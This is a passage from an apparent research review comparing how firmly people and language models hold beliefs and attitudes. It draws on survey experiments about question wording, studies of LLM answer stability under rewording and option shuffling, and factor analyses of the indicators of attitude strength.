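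The probability of the chosen answer was also a poor guide to whether shuffling the categories would change it. Huang and colleagues also measured certainty in a way that the order could not affect. They showed the model each category alone, compared its probabilities for yes and no, and calculated the leading category's share of the total support. Shuffling changed more than a third of the answers where that share was below 80%, but only 7% where it was at least 99.9%. Yet the average probability of the answer chosen from the full list ranged only from 93% to 99.5% across these groups. Even an average of 93% implies an average lead of at least 86 points over the second choice. Whether probability predicts stability therefore depends on which probability researchers measure.

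The changes look rather like the close votes in the sampling model, because shuffling mostly switched the answer between options that the tested model already ranked highly. In more than 90% of the changes, the old answer, the new one or both were among the three categories with the most support when the model judged each category alone.

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how familiar a statement was by the probability a model gave to its key words. Unfamiliar, synthetic statements often disturbed the models' answers more than fictional ones did.

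### Agreement and length of reasoning

The nearest equivalent of Koriat and Adiv's seven rounds is agreement among a model's answers when it is asked the same question repeatedly and picks tokens with some randomness. *CAR* (2026) treats the share of answers with the most common meaning as a measure of stability, not accuracy. Recent models' answers still vary between runs. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an accuracy of 74% but a consistency score of 58%. The gap was smaller for Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, which had 80% accuracy and 74% consistency.

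Repeated answers can agree because they share an error. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, sampled eight open models eight times on each of 1,171 problems, including two Qwen3 models that could answer with or without written reasoning. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For Qwen3-32B on a set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%. Matching errors are harder to remove by majority vote. But they don't undermine repeated questioning as a measure of what a model believes, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time looks more like a person with a false belief than like someone guessing.

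The evidence so far suggests that answers that agree across samples may not survive other changes. Althoubi describes a 2026 study by Ding in which shuffling the options of multiple-choice questions cut the accuracy of majority answers from 50% to 29%. Much of the agreement apparently reflected an option's position rather than its content. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, gave the same answer when they sent the same question again, but shuffling the options changed 13% of its answers on average across five tests.

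He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, found a similar contrast within conversations. When they repeated mathematics questions to Gemini 1.5 Flash nine times, its accuracy moved by no more than 2.8 percentage points. When they kept telling it to think again, accuracy fell from 41% to a low of 30%. They had turned off the randomness in the model's choice of tokens, so its answers should be consistent almost by default. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) avoids this problem by counting agreement across paraphrases, as Faghih and colleagues did.

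Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the length of that reasoning seems the most natural counterpart of response time, though the two are only weakly alike. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), five reasoning models wrote more on puzzles that took people longer, but the correlations were only .16 to .30. Length also includes reasoning written after the model has reached its answer, whereas Koriat and Adiv measured response time only until the student chose. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), five reasoning models produced 41–52% of their reasoning after first reaching the answer they would eventually give.

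Longer reasoning tends to accompany difficulty. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median reasoning behind wrong answers was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as that behind right ones, depending on the test, though the lengths overlapped a great deal. A wrong answer can still be stable, however, and the few results that bear on stability show no link with length. *Landscape of Thoughts* (2025) found that models whose intermediate answers matched their final ones more often did not have shorter reasoning. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared pairs of responses from models including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 and found that the ratio of the two lengths was about the same whether or not the answer had changed. This is only an indirect test, because the ratio cannot show whether longer reasoning in the first response makes a later change more likely.

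Signals inside the model may be more useful. He and colleagues trained a probe on the activations of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to predict whether the model would change its answer at the next turn. The probe helped, but they tried this on only one model.

### Whether an answer made on the spot can express a belief

Most people have never considered whether giraffes live wild in Antarctica, but they would immediately say no. It would be strange to claim that they had no belief about this until someone asked. They already had knowledge about giraffes and Antarctica from which the answer follows. Some psychologists treat attitudes in a similar way. Schwarz describes a proposal by Roger Tourangeau that an attitude is the store of beliefs from which people sample, rather than any one judgment that results. Koriat and Adiv likewise suggest that a person's underlying attitude is whatever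 the whole pool of considerations implies, even if a particular sample supports the opposite view.

On this view, a model could believe something without having a stored answer if what it learned in training reliably leads to that answer. Faghih and colleagues come close to this position when they interpret a correct answer to at least one wording of a question as a sign that the model has the knowledge but does not always retrieve it. The model could also have answered correctly by luck, though this is less likely when questions are open-ended.

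In Schwarz's account, people do not have attitudes but only form judgments, which match when the circumstances supply similar material. The psychologists Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken object that this confuses variation in people's answers with variation in the attitude itself, which may be a steady tendency even though the answers vary around it. Schwarz replies that no experiment can decide between the two accounts because both fit all the findings, and he prefers his own because it assumes less.

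It is also unclear whether models' answers reflect stored views or are made on the spot. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) gave eight models an 18-item questionnaire ten times, and the average scores from reworded items correlated .99 with the originals. The models could have a settled outlook, or the paraphrases could simply have given them nearly the same material to work from. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that changing the deployment context, the setting in which a model is used, produced significant shifts in models' preferences in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for rewording. A model's confidence can also form as it answers. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), models that work with both images and text became more confident after writing out their reasoning, partly because what they had just written committed them to an answer, and not because they were more likely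 to be right.

Schwarz's argument is more persuasive for attitudes than for beliefs. Evaluations are meant to guide action, so they should depend partly on the situation. It makes sense to like umbrellas more when it rains, but whether Oslo is in Norway does not depend on the situation. If a model's preferences shift with its deployment, it may just be responding sensibly to a new task. If its answer about Oslo shifts too, that is a reason to doubt that it believes Oslo is in Norway. A model could work out the answer afresh each time and still count as believing it, as long as it reached the same answer in other wordings, in other settings and in the middle of other work.

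## Question wording: 27 survey experiments and their counterparts in language models

If giving the same answer to different wordings of a question is a sign of belief, people with strong attitudes should do it more reliably than people with weak ones. Pollsters long assumed that they did. In a 1951 handbook on writing questions, Stanley Payne held that a question could lean heavily to either side without much affecting people who felt strongly about the issue. In *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects*, Krosnick and Schuman (1988) found only three earlier studies of this assumption, with inconsistent results, and reported 27 experiments of their own. Response effects are changes in answers caused by the wording, form or order of questions.

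Krosnick and Schuman gave three reasons to expect strong attitudes to resist changes in question wording. One is that strong attitudes tend to be extreme. "Not allowing" speeches against democracy sounds milder than "forbidding" them, though the two have the same effect. A person who mildly dislikes such speeches may therefore say no both to allowing them and to forbidding them, while a person who detests them will say no to allowing them and yes to forbidding them.

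Strong attitudes also come with clearer and more accessible feelings and memories, so people who hold them don't need the hints that others may take from a question while working out what they think. Finally, some questions contain an argument, such as that a gun law would interfere with citizens' rights. Strong attitudes resist persuasion in general, so they should also resist an argument in a question.

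### Ten years of split surveys

The experiments were part of telephone surveys of American adults that the University of Michigan conducted between September 1974 and April 1984. In each experiment, a random half of the national sample heard one version of a question and the other half heard another. Interviewers then asked everyone how strongly they felt about the issue, how important it was to their vote in congressional elections, or how certain they were of their view. Because each person heard only one version, the experiments could measure how much the wording changed a group's answers, but not identify the individuals whose answers depended on it. The prediction was that wording would affect the answers of people with strong attitudes less than those of people with weak ones.

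Changing the wording shifted answers by a statistically significant amount in 23 of the 27 experiments, and three of the other four came close. But attitude strength made almost no difference to the size of the shift. Some experiments included two follow-up questions, which gave 31 tests in all. The strong group moved less in 15 of them and more in 16. When Krosnick and Schuman pooled the experiments, the strong groups had moved 0.4 percentage points more than the weak ones, a difference indistinguishable from zero (*z* = 0.24, where about 2 would be significant).

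An early result suggested that question order has less effect on people with stronger attitudes. Fewer people say that a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion if they have just answered a question about abortion in cases of a serious defect in the baby. In August 1979, this change of order moved answers by 10.1 points among people who were very certain of their views on abortion and by 28.1 among people who found the issue difficult. The effect was also smaller among people who considered the issue more important (7 points) than among those who considered it less important (23 points). Krosnick and Schuman then repeated the experiment three times with the certainty question, and the gaps were much smaller. The effects for certain and uncertain people were 15.1 and 17.8 points in the first repeat, 7.6 and 12.1 in the second, and 25.0 and 22.0 in the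 third. In a similar experiment about trade with Japan, the effect was 30.7 points for the certain and 22.7 for the uncertain. Krosnick and Schuman could find nothing unusual about the first survey and attributed its result to chance.

The question about speeches against democracy also failed to show that wording affects strong attitudes less. More people would "not allow" such speeches than would "forbid" them, by 17.0 points among the very certain and 18.9 points among the rest. In a second experiment, which measured strength of feeling, changing the verb shifted the answers of people with intense attitudes by 21.7 points and did not shift the others' answers. The difference between these two groups was significant, but in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

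Adding an opposing argument to a question had inconsistent effects. In 1975, adding the objection about gun owners' rights did not change support for gun permits among people with extremely strong feelings about them, but lowered it by 6.9 points among the others. Three years later, it lowered support by 9.1 points among people with strong feelings and raised it by 5.0 points among the others. Four further experiments compared a statement to agree or disagree with ("Individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime...") with a choice between the two causes. People tend to agree with whatever statement they hear, and in all four experiments this tendency was somewhat greater among those who felt strongly.

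### The oil question and the choice of scale

One experiment seems at first to contradict all this. In late 1982, interviewers said that some people expected America's oil to run out in about 15 years while others expected there to be plenty in 25 years, and asked which view was closer to right. (This is a question about a belief rather than an attitude, in the sense used here.) People were more likely to choose whichever answer they heard last. When the answer that oil would run out was moved from first to last, the share choosing it rose from 7.8% to 16.7% among people who were very certain, and from 28.7% to 47.0% among people who were not. The increase was 8.9 points for the first group and 18.3 for the second, so certainty appears to have halved the effect.

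Measured in odds, the two groups moved by about the same amount, and the certain slightly more. The odds of an answer are the share of people who give it divided by the share who don't. Among the certain, the odds of "used up" went from 0.085 to 0.200, which is 2.4 times as high. Among the uncertain, they went from 0.40 to 0.89, or 2.2 times as high. Using a significance test that works on a logarithmic scale related to odds, Krosnick and Schuman found no sign that the groups moved by different amounts. They repeated the experiment in 1983 and got the same result.

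Simple ratios of percentages are worse than either. "Used up" became 2.1 times as common among respondents who were certain and 1.6 times as common among those who were uncertain, which makes the certain respondents look more suggestible. But if one counts "plenty" answers instead, the ratio is larger among the uncertain. An odds ratio at least has the same size whichever answer one counts.

The argument for using odds is that few people in a lopsided group are close to switching answers. If everyone leans somewhat toward one answer, and hearing an answer last pushes everyone toward it equally hard, only people near the dividing line will change their answers. Over 90% of the certain group said "plenty" when they heard it last, so presumably few of them were near the line. A push that multiplied the odds by 2.3 in both groups would take 7.8% to 16% and 28.7% to 48%, which is almost exactly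 what happened.

Krosnick and Schuman thought this adjustment appropriate and concluded that certainty did not determine the size of the effect. That is right if the question is whether the order of the answers has less influence on people who are certain, but less clearly right if it is whose answers stay the same. People who are certain may be hard to move because they are far from the dividing line, and extremity was one of the three reasons for expecting strength to help. Percentage points are the better measure for a pollster who wants to know how many answers depend on the wording, and on that measure certainty did go with smaller shifts.

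The table makes the same comparison for five of the experiments, with odds ratios worked out from the published percentages.

| What changed | Shift among people with strong attitudes | Shift among the others | Odds ratio, strong | Odds ratio, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of answers (oil, 1982) | 8.9 points | 18.3 points | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Order of questions (abortion, 1979) | 10.1 | 28.1 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
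| "Forbid" or "allow" (speeches, 1983) | 17.0 | 18.9 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Agree–disagree or a choice (crime, 1975) | 16.9 | 9.7 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Middle option offered (marijuana, 1976) | 9.5 | 23.2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Changing the scale can remove an apparent benefit of strength, as it does for oil, but it can't make the general claim hold. The pooled comparison used differences in percentages, the scale on which strength appeared to help for oil, and still came out at zero. The 1979 abortion result held on both scales but failed to replicate.

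### The exception

Strong attitudes reliably resisted only one kind of wording change, the addition of a middle option (last row). In one experiment, interviewers asked whether penalties for using marijuana should be more strict or less strict, and offered half the sample a third choice, "about the same as they are now". Offering this choice raised the share choosing it by 9.5 points among people who felt strongly and by 23.2 points among the rest. The corresponding increases were 5.6 and 26.7 points in another marijuana experiment, and 5.9 and 22.8 points in one on the Vietnam War. The gap between the two groups averaged 17.2 points across the three experiments (*z* = 4.80).

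Even here the result depends on the scale. In the 1976 marijuana experiment the odds ratios were 2.5 and 3.5, much closer together than the percentages suggest, and the difference was not significant on the logarithmic scale. In the other two experiments it fell just short of significance on that scale.

Krosnick and Schuman regard the middle option as a special case. People with weak attitudes tend to hold moderate views, but few people volunteer an answer that the interviewer hasn't offered. On this reading, offering a middle option lets people report moderate views they already hold rather than swaying them. If so, the one result that supports the common claim provides little evidence about resistance to the influence of wording.

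### Why strength failed to protect

The most obvious possible explanation is poor measurement of attitude strength, which relied on a single follow-up question. Krosnick and Schuman acknowledged that such questions were only moderately reliable, but argued that poor measures should still have produced a weak relationship, usually in the predicted direction, whereas their results went in both directions. In other research, the same kinds of question had predicted stability and resistance to persuasion. Krosnick and Schuman also considered whether people who care nothing about an issue might be less affected by wording because they don't listen closely, which would leave those in the middle most affected. They found no such pattern where their follow-ups distinguished more than two levels of strength.

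People rated the strength of their attitudes after answering, so the wording could have affected the ratings too. The ratings were generally similar under both wordings. As a further check, interviewers asked some people both versions of a question months apart and measured strength only in the first interview. An argument against required union membership moved people with intense attitudes by 8.5 points and the others by 7.6.

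Krosnick and Schuman concluded that response effects do not work as they had supposed. *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988), published the same year, suggests a possible explanation. It divides answering into four stages: people interpret the question, retrieve relevant beliefs and feelings, combine these into a judgment, and choose a response. A strong attitude should help most with retrieval and judgment. It offers less protection if an earlier question changes what people think the current one is about, or if they find it easier to say "agree" than "disagree". For example, a person can be quite sure about abortion and still interpret a question about it differently after one about birth defects.

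Ten years later, Lavine, Huff and colleagues (1998), in *The Moderating Influence of Attitude Strength on the Susceptibility to Context Effects*, returned to measurement as a partial explanation. They gave people several measures of strength, waited three weeks, and then tested whether earlier questions affected answers to later ones. People with weak attitudes showed significantly larger effects on one of two issues. A second experiment defined strength as how closely an attitude was tied to a person's other attitudes, and found a similar result. In the third, strength made a significant difference when they measured it with many items covering several dimensions, but not when they used a single item.

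That is a fair reply to the single follow-up question, and because of the three-week gap, the test questions could not have influenced the ratings of strength. But it concerns only the effects of surrounding questions. On those effects, Krosnick and Schuman's own results were slightly in the expected direction, by an average of 2.8 points, so the two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do.

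Bassili and Krosnick (2000), in *Do Strength-Related Attitude Properties Determine Susceptibility to Response Effects?*, examined other response effects, adding answer speed and extremity to the usual self-reports of attitude strength. No single property consistently predicted who would resist, and different properties mattered for different effects. An index combining the properties was not a reliable predictor either, which suggests that better measurement is not the whole answer. They concluded that response effects have several causes and that the properties associated with strength are distinct from one another. Studies of how the indicators correlate examine this second conclusion more directly.

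A person's answer can depend on wording even when the attitude behind it is strong by other measures. This complicates the use of rewording to test belief in language models. If a model's answer changes when a question is reworded, the belief may be weak, or the new wording may only have changed how the model read the question or chose among the options.

### The same changes given to language models

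Researchers have since run many of these experiments on models. In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024) took questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel and altered them in five ways that shift people's answers, including switching between "allow" and "forbid", reversing the options and adding a middle one. They also made three changes that generally don't affect people's answers, such as swapping letters within words. They used 2,578 pairs of questions and collected 50 answers to each version from each of nine models. The models, all now long out of date, included several sizes of Llama 2 and two versions of GPT-3.5.

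No model shifted as people do on all five kinds of change, and every model shifted significantly on some misspellings. Llama 2 chat models, which were trained on human feedback, were less affected than the base versions by the changes that sway people but more affected by the misspellings.

Some of the question pairs differed in content as well as form. One version of a question described voting as a privilege that comes with responsibilities, and the other as a fundamental right. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes the test of people's tendency to agree, which covered only 176 questions and used phrases such as "Wouldn't you agree". The negative form itself influences people's answers, so the test confuses that influence with the tendency to agree.

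Much of the wording effect in language models comes from the answer options rather than the question. *Questioning the survey responses of LLMs* tested 43 models on a US Census Bureau survey and found that the order and labels of the options governed their answers. For example, models tended to choose whichever option was labeled "A". *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) asked nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, in the original form and with changes such as typos, synonyms, paraphrases and reversed scales, 25 times each. All nine favored the last option. Llama 3.1 8B chose one answer more than 20 times as often when it came last as when it came first.

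Larger models' answers changed less when the wording changed. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro often gave exactly the same distribution of 25 answers on over half the questions after a change, while the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, averaged under 5%. But this measure mixes sensitivity to wording with randomness, and the smaller models also gave more varied answers to an unchanged question. If a model says yes 60% of the time whatever the wording, two batches of 25 answers will have the same number of yeses only about 12% of the time, so the model will appear sensitive to wording even though it isn't.

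When a question included a middle option, people with weak attitudes moved to it most. Among models, three of the larger ones (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral 7B) consistently moved toward the center, while the smaller ones moved erratically or not at all. This doesn't directly contradict the human finding, because it compares different models rather than firmer and weaker answers within one model. Still, a model's move to "neutral" is not a reliable sign that it had no view.

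Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested whether models' factual answers stay the same more often than their opinions do when questions are reworded. They gave models from four families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) three sets of factual questions and three sets of questions about politics and values, with randomness turned off. For each question and kind of change, they measured how often the different versions got the model's most common answer.

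| Kind of change | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms for some words | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| New labels for the options | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| New layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| New order of options | 0.485 | 0.328 |

Factual answers were more consistent overall, at 0.849 against 0.787, but the gap was small when words were replaced with synonyms and larger when the layout or order changed. Consistency was not a general trait of a model either, since the same model could answer consistently when questions were paraphrased but very inconsistently when the answer options were reordered.

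The scores for reordered options are strikingly low. Huang and colleagues found that shuffling 20 options changed fewer than a fifth of Qwen3-8B's answers, so the low scores may be partly due to which models the study used or how it matched answers after a shuffle. The scores for paraphrase are fairly high and easier to trust. Kamal and colleagues advise against treating an answer as a stable belief unless it stays the same when the prompt varies, which is a sensible minimum. But *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) notes that using more prompts does not by itself show whether a model understood the question and answered from some inner belief.

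Unlike most of these changes, slanted wording isn't meant to preserve a question's meaning. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), researchers built a political premise into questions on 23 combinations of topic and country, and compared models' positions under premises favoring opposite sides. On a five-point scale, the difference was 1.26 points for Qwen 3.6 27B and 0.37 for Command A. These premises resemble the objection added to the gun question. A model that shifts its position may be treating the premise as new information or as a hint about what the user thinks, so the shift is weaker evidence that it lacks a view than a shift under a neutral paraphrase would be.

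A related test describes the same choice in terms of gains or losses. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) let models read cards with further details before choosing between a safe option and a gamble. Two of the six still chose the safe option at rates that differed by 28 to 66 percentage points between the wordings. The difference was 19 points among students who opened at most one card, and there was no clear difference among those who opened more, but the students decided how many to open, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. None of the six models reasoned at length before answering. The paper cites a 2026 study by Ge and colleagues in which reasoning models were largely insensitive to this kind of wording.

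Other recent results also suggest that neutral rewording has fairly little effect on models' answers. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, models' overall choices held steady when the dilemmas were paraphrased under strict rules. Each paraphrase had to keep the same facts and the same two actions in the same order, and could not add hazards or moral rules. The paper therefore limits its claim to rewrites of this kind. Reordering the options is the change that most often alters models' answers, so keeping their order probably removed a large source of instability.

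The problem of scale also appears in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), which measured how 106 models reacted when a question about an option ended with "right?". Many became less likely to approve the option, but the size of the drop depended on the rest of the wording. Approval fell by an average of 1.4 points when the question named both options, and by 17.0 points when it asked only whether the option would do. The second wording gets far more approval to begin with, so its approval rate has more room to fall.

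Adding "right?" cut one model's approval from 24% to 4% under one wording and from 59% to 8% under another. The second fall is more than twice as large in percentage points, but approval fell by about five-sixths in both cases. A researcher comparing the falls in percentage points could easily conclude that the model held its view much less firmly in the second case.

### Does answer probability predict resistance to rephrasing?

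Krosnick and Schuman had to rely on what people said about their own certainty. Models can report their confidence too, but those reports are also open to response effects. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) scored how stable models' stated confidence was under rewording. The average score was 0.99 when the researchers reworded the request for an answer and 0.91 when they reworded the request for a confidence rating. Researchers can at least measure answer probability without asking a separate question about confidence.

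In *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the most direct evidence that this probability predicts resistance. They put each question to a model in 12 prompts and scored it by the share of prompt pairs in which the model was right on one prompt and wrong on the other. If one of the 12 prompts draws a wrong answer, 11 of the 66 pairs are split this way, for a score of 0.17. If three do, the score is 0.41. On a test of common sense, three small models gave their answers higher probabilities on the questions with low scores.

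That supports the idea, but less strongly than it seems to. Zhuo and colleagues averaged the probability over the same 12 prompts they used to measure instability. A model whose answer keeps changing will often be close to a tie between answers on some of those prompts, so its low average probability partly reflects the same instability. A proper forecast would take the probability from one wording and test it on others, just as Conner and colleagues measured the stability of attitudes before using them to predict behavior. The instability score also ignores changes from one wrong answer to another, which matter if the aim is to learn what a model believes rather than how often it is right.

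There is some reason to expect a forecast to work. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, and a rewording cuts the odds of its preferred answer by a factor of 2.3, about the size of the effect in the oil experiment. If the preferred answer had a probability of 95%, it falls to 89%, and the model still gives that answer. If it had a probability of 60%, the same rewording lowers it to 39%, and the model's answer changes. Researchers who record the probabilities before and after can report the size of the wording's effect as well as whether the answer changed, which avoids much of the dispute about scales.

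Evidence from very small disturbances supports this. *Exact on Paper* (2026) examined changes in how a server runs a model, which leave the prompt unchanged but can introduce tiny numerical differences. It measured the gap between the two most likely tokens at the closest points of each answer. The tenth of answers with the narrowest gaps contained 70% of those whose grades flipped. Given one answer that flipped and one that didn't, the one that flipped had the narrower gap 89% of the time. But answer length alone distinguished them almost as well, at 88%, because a long answer contains more near-ties where a different token could be chosen.

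Larger disturbances are harder to forecast. In the study by Huang and colleagues, even the answers that changed most often when the options were reordered had average probabilities of about 93%. For such an answer to lose to a single rival, its odds must fall by a factor of more than 13. A better predictor came from showing the model each option alone, so a probability seems to be a good guide to an answer's resistance only when whatever is being changed did not help produce that probability.

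Contrary to Zhuo and colleagues, Tjuatja and colleagues found that models were unlikely to shift significantly on altered survey questions when they were more uncertain about the original ones. They describe this as unlike people, but Krosnick and Schuman had found that uncertain people were no more susceptible to most such changes than more certain people. The two studies of models also used different measures. Tjuatja and colleagues measured shifts of opinion in a particular direction, while Zhuo and colleagues measured any change between right and wrong answers.

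The probability a model assigns to an answer also depends on how the answer is phrased. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scored models on several phrasings of each option instead of one. When "Talc is softer than diamonds" became "Diamond is harder than talc", the option's score rose from −18.5 to −10.5. If these are natural logarithms of probabilities, as is usual, the second phrasing was about 3,000 times as probable as the first, although anyone who believes one believes the other. On a set of easy science questions in English, a model with a billion parameters went from wrong to right on 102 questions and from right to wrong on 149 when the scoring allowed for other phrasings. Some of its original right answers had apparently scored highest because of their phrasing. A low probability for a sentence may therefore reflect doubt about the claim or only an uncommon way of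 stating it.

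## Is strength one quantity? Studies of how its indicators relate

A single score for how firmly someone holds a view makes sense only if all the indicators of strength measure one quantity. Bassili and Krosnick doubted that they do, because different indicators predicted resistance to different changes in wording. Other researchers have tested the idea by examining how certainty, importance, knowledge and other indicators relate to one another.

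### Factor analysis

Researchers usually use factor analysis, which models the correlations among many measures as the result of a few hidden quantities, called factors. A measure's loading on a factor indicates how closely the two are related. If one factor explains all the correlations, the correlation between any two measures should equal the product of their loadings, so four measures that each load .8 should all correlate .64 with one another. A single factor could not produce, for example, a pattern in which importance and knowledge correlate .64, certainty and extremity correlate .64, and every other pair of these four measures correlates only .20.

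In exploratory factor analysis, the researcher doesn't decide beforehand which measures belong together. Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008), in *Emerging perspectives on the structure and function of attitude strength*, report such an analysis, which Visser carried out ten years earlier on attitudes to capital punishment and legalized abortion. It found two factors for each issue, with these loadings.

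| Indicator | Capital punishment, factor 1 | Capital punishment, factor 2 | Abortion, factor 1 | Abortion, factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | .78 | .36 | .70 | .42 |
| Knowledge | .86 | .19 | .77 | .29 |
| Amount of thought given to the issue | .88 | .14 | .93 | .05 |
| Certainty | .46 | .75 | .36 | .79 |
| Extremity | .05 | .83 | .23 | .75 |
| Agreement between feelings and thoughts | .29 | .76 | .08 | .84 |

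If the two factors are uncorrelated, the capital punishment figures imply a correlation of about .74 between importance and knowledge, but only about .20 between knowledge and extremity. Combining all six indicators into a single score would produce similar results for someone who has read a great deal about the death penalty and someone who merely takes an extreme view of it.

Pomerantz, Chaiken and Tordesillas (1995), in *Attitude Strength and Resistance Processes*, also found two factors among five indicators. They called these commitment and embeddedness, the latter meaning how closely an attitude connects to a person's values and sense of self. People high in either were more inclined to act on their attitudes, but the two factors related differently to resistance. For instance, more committed people judged evidence more selectively and became more extreme in their attitudes.

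Many researchers relied on results like these to justify averaging the indicators into one or two scores. Confirmatory factor analysis tests more directly whether they should. The researcher specifies a model in advance and calculates how far the correlations it predicts are from the observed ones. Visser used this method to test whether questions about importance and knowledge measured the same thing. On a common index of misfit, the root mean square error of approximation, values up to about 0.06 are acceptable. The model with one shared factor scored 0.37 for capital punishment and 0.39 for abortion, while a model with separate factors scored 0.03 and 0.06. The exploratory analysis had grouped importance and knowledge together using the same correlations.

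The two results are compatible, because importance and knowledge seem to be related in the way that height and weight are. Tall people tend to be heavier, so an exploratory analysis of people's bodies would probably group height with weight. But two measurements of someone's height agree almost perfectly with each other and much less well with the person's weight, so a model that treated all of them as measurements of one thing would fit badly.

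Krosnick, Boninger and colleagues (1993) had already run confirmatory tests on a longer list of properties in three studies, reported in *Attitude Strength: One Construct or Many Related Constructs?* They examined extremity, certainty, importance, knowledge, intensity, interest, direct experience, accessibility, the range of positions a person rejects or has no view on, and the agreement between feelings and thoughts. They measured properties by more than one method to separate real relationships between them from the similarity that comes from asking about them in the same format. Some of the properties were strongly related, but most were not. They concluded that it made most sense to treat all of the properties as distinct.

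That conclusion goes slightly beyond the statistics. A model with separate but correlated factors is more flexible than a one-factor model, so it always fits the data at least as well. The misfit index penalizes that flexibility, and the gap between 0.37 and 0.03 leaves little doubt that importance and knowledge differ. But distinct properties can still have something in common. Vocabulary and mental arithmetic, for example, are different abilities, yet people who are good at one tend to be good at the other.

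### Causes and effects

Eaton and colleagues think further factor analysis is unlikely to settle the matter, because both kinds show only how measures vary together. They propose comparing the indicators' causes and effects instead. Researchers need to separate two indicators if their causes or effects differ, even if they correlate highly, but there is little point in separating indicators that share the same causes and effects, even if they correlate imperfectly.

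By this test, importance and certainty are different. In a set of studies from 2003, people who were certain of their attitude to a policy were less likely than others to find any candidate but their own acceptable. How important the attitude was to them made no difference. Both properties predicted whether people intended to vote, but only importance predicted whether they did. A campaign could therefore ask about importance to predict turnout, and about certainty to predict who might switch sides.

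Importance and knowledge even had opposite effects on how people responded to conflicting evidence about an issue. Those who knew more about the issue tended to become more moderate, though this effect was only marginally significant, while those who cared more about it moved less toward the middle. People who cared about the issue also wanted to learn more about it, whereas those who already knew a lot were not especially interested in further information. Importance came from self-interest, core values and how much the issue mattered to people close to them, while knowledge came from following the news.

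Eaton and colleagues also cite a 1992 study by Berger that compared certainty with accessibility. Repeatedly expressing an attitude made it more accessible but no more certain, while repeatedly seeing information about its object made it more certain but no more accessible. More certain attitudes guided behavior better, but more accessible ones did not. That last result conflicts with the 1984 election study and with the experiments that Glasman and Albarracín pooled, and it would be rash to prefer one study to all of those. But the finding that certainty and accessibility have different causes doesn't depend on that result.

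*Development of Attitude Strength Over the Life Cycle* (Visser and Krosnick, 1998) gives some support to both sides. Visser and Krosnick found that people change their attitudes more easily in early and late adulthood than in middle age. Importance, certainty and people's sense of how much they know are all higher in middle age, which looks like one quantity rising and falling over a lifetime. But these properties correlated differently with education, gender and race, which would not happen if they reflected a single quantity.

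Eaton and colleagues conclude from such evidence that "attitude strength" is an umbrella term for a family of outcomes that different causes produce through different mental processes. Citing a 2006 review by Visser, George Bizer and Krosnick, they report that no comparison of this sort had found two indicators with common causes or entirely overlapping effects. Knowing that an attitude is strong therefore gives only a rough idea of what the person will do, and a better prediction requires knowing what makes it strong.

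This is a demanding standard, since almost any two measures will differ in some cause or effect, if only because one is more reliable than the other. When certainty has a statistically significant effect on something and importance doesn't, the difference between the two effects may still be due to chance. Results in opposite directions, like those for importance and knowledge, are better evidence that two measures are distinct.

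There is also a practical case for keeping the general concept. Eaton and colleagues accept part of it, and would still use the word "strength" to separate attitudes that last and matter from those that don't. An index can also be useful without measuring any one thing. Doctors estimate the risk of a heart attack by combining age, blood pressure and smoking, which are not measures of the same quantity. But such an index has to be built for a particular outcome. An index for forecasting turnout would give importance a lot of weight and certainty almost none, while one for forecasting loyalty to a candidate would do the reverse. This may be why combined indexes have an uneven record. Bassili's index predicted stability and resistance to counterarguments, but Bassili and Krosnick's did not reliably predict response effects.

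### Clarity and correctness

Certainty itself may have more than one component. Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker (2007), in *Unpacking attitude certainty*, divide it into clarity, the sense of knowing what one's attitude is, and correctness, the sense that the attitude is right. Someone can know that they dislike a colleague while suspecting that the dislike is unfair.

The first of their four experiments used factor analysis and found that people's answers about clarity and correctness formed separate groups. In the second, expressing an attitude repeatedly raised clarity. In the third, undergraduates gave their opinion of a new university policy and then learned that either a majority or a minority of students shared it (Rucker, Tormala and colleagues, 2014, *Consumer Conviction and Commitment*). Learning that a majority agreed raised correctness. The fourth measured people's resistance to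 a message that argued against their attitudes. Resistance increased with clarity and with correctness, each independently of the other.

Two people can report the same certainty, and resist the same argument equally well, for different reasons. But their attitudes would presumably not be equally stable if circumstances changed. Someone who feels correct because everyone agrees, for example, should be more likely to waver on learning that opinion has shifted. Consistent with this, Eaton and colleagues describe experiments in which students discussed campus issues by computer with people whose apparent views were either uniform or mixed. Students in the mixed groups were more likely to change their attitudes when they later read an opposing message.

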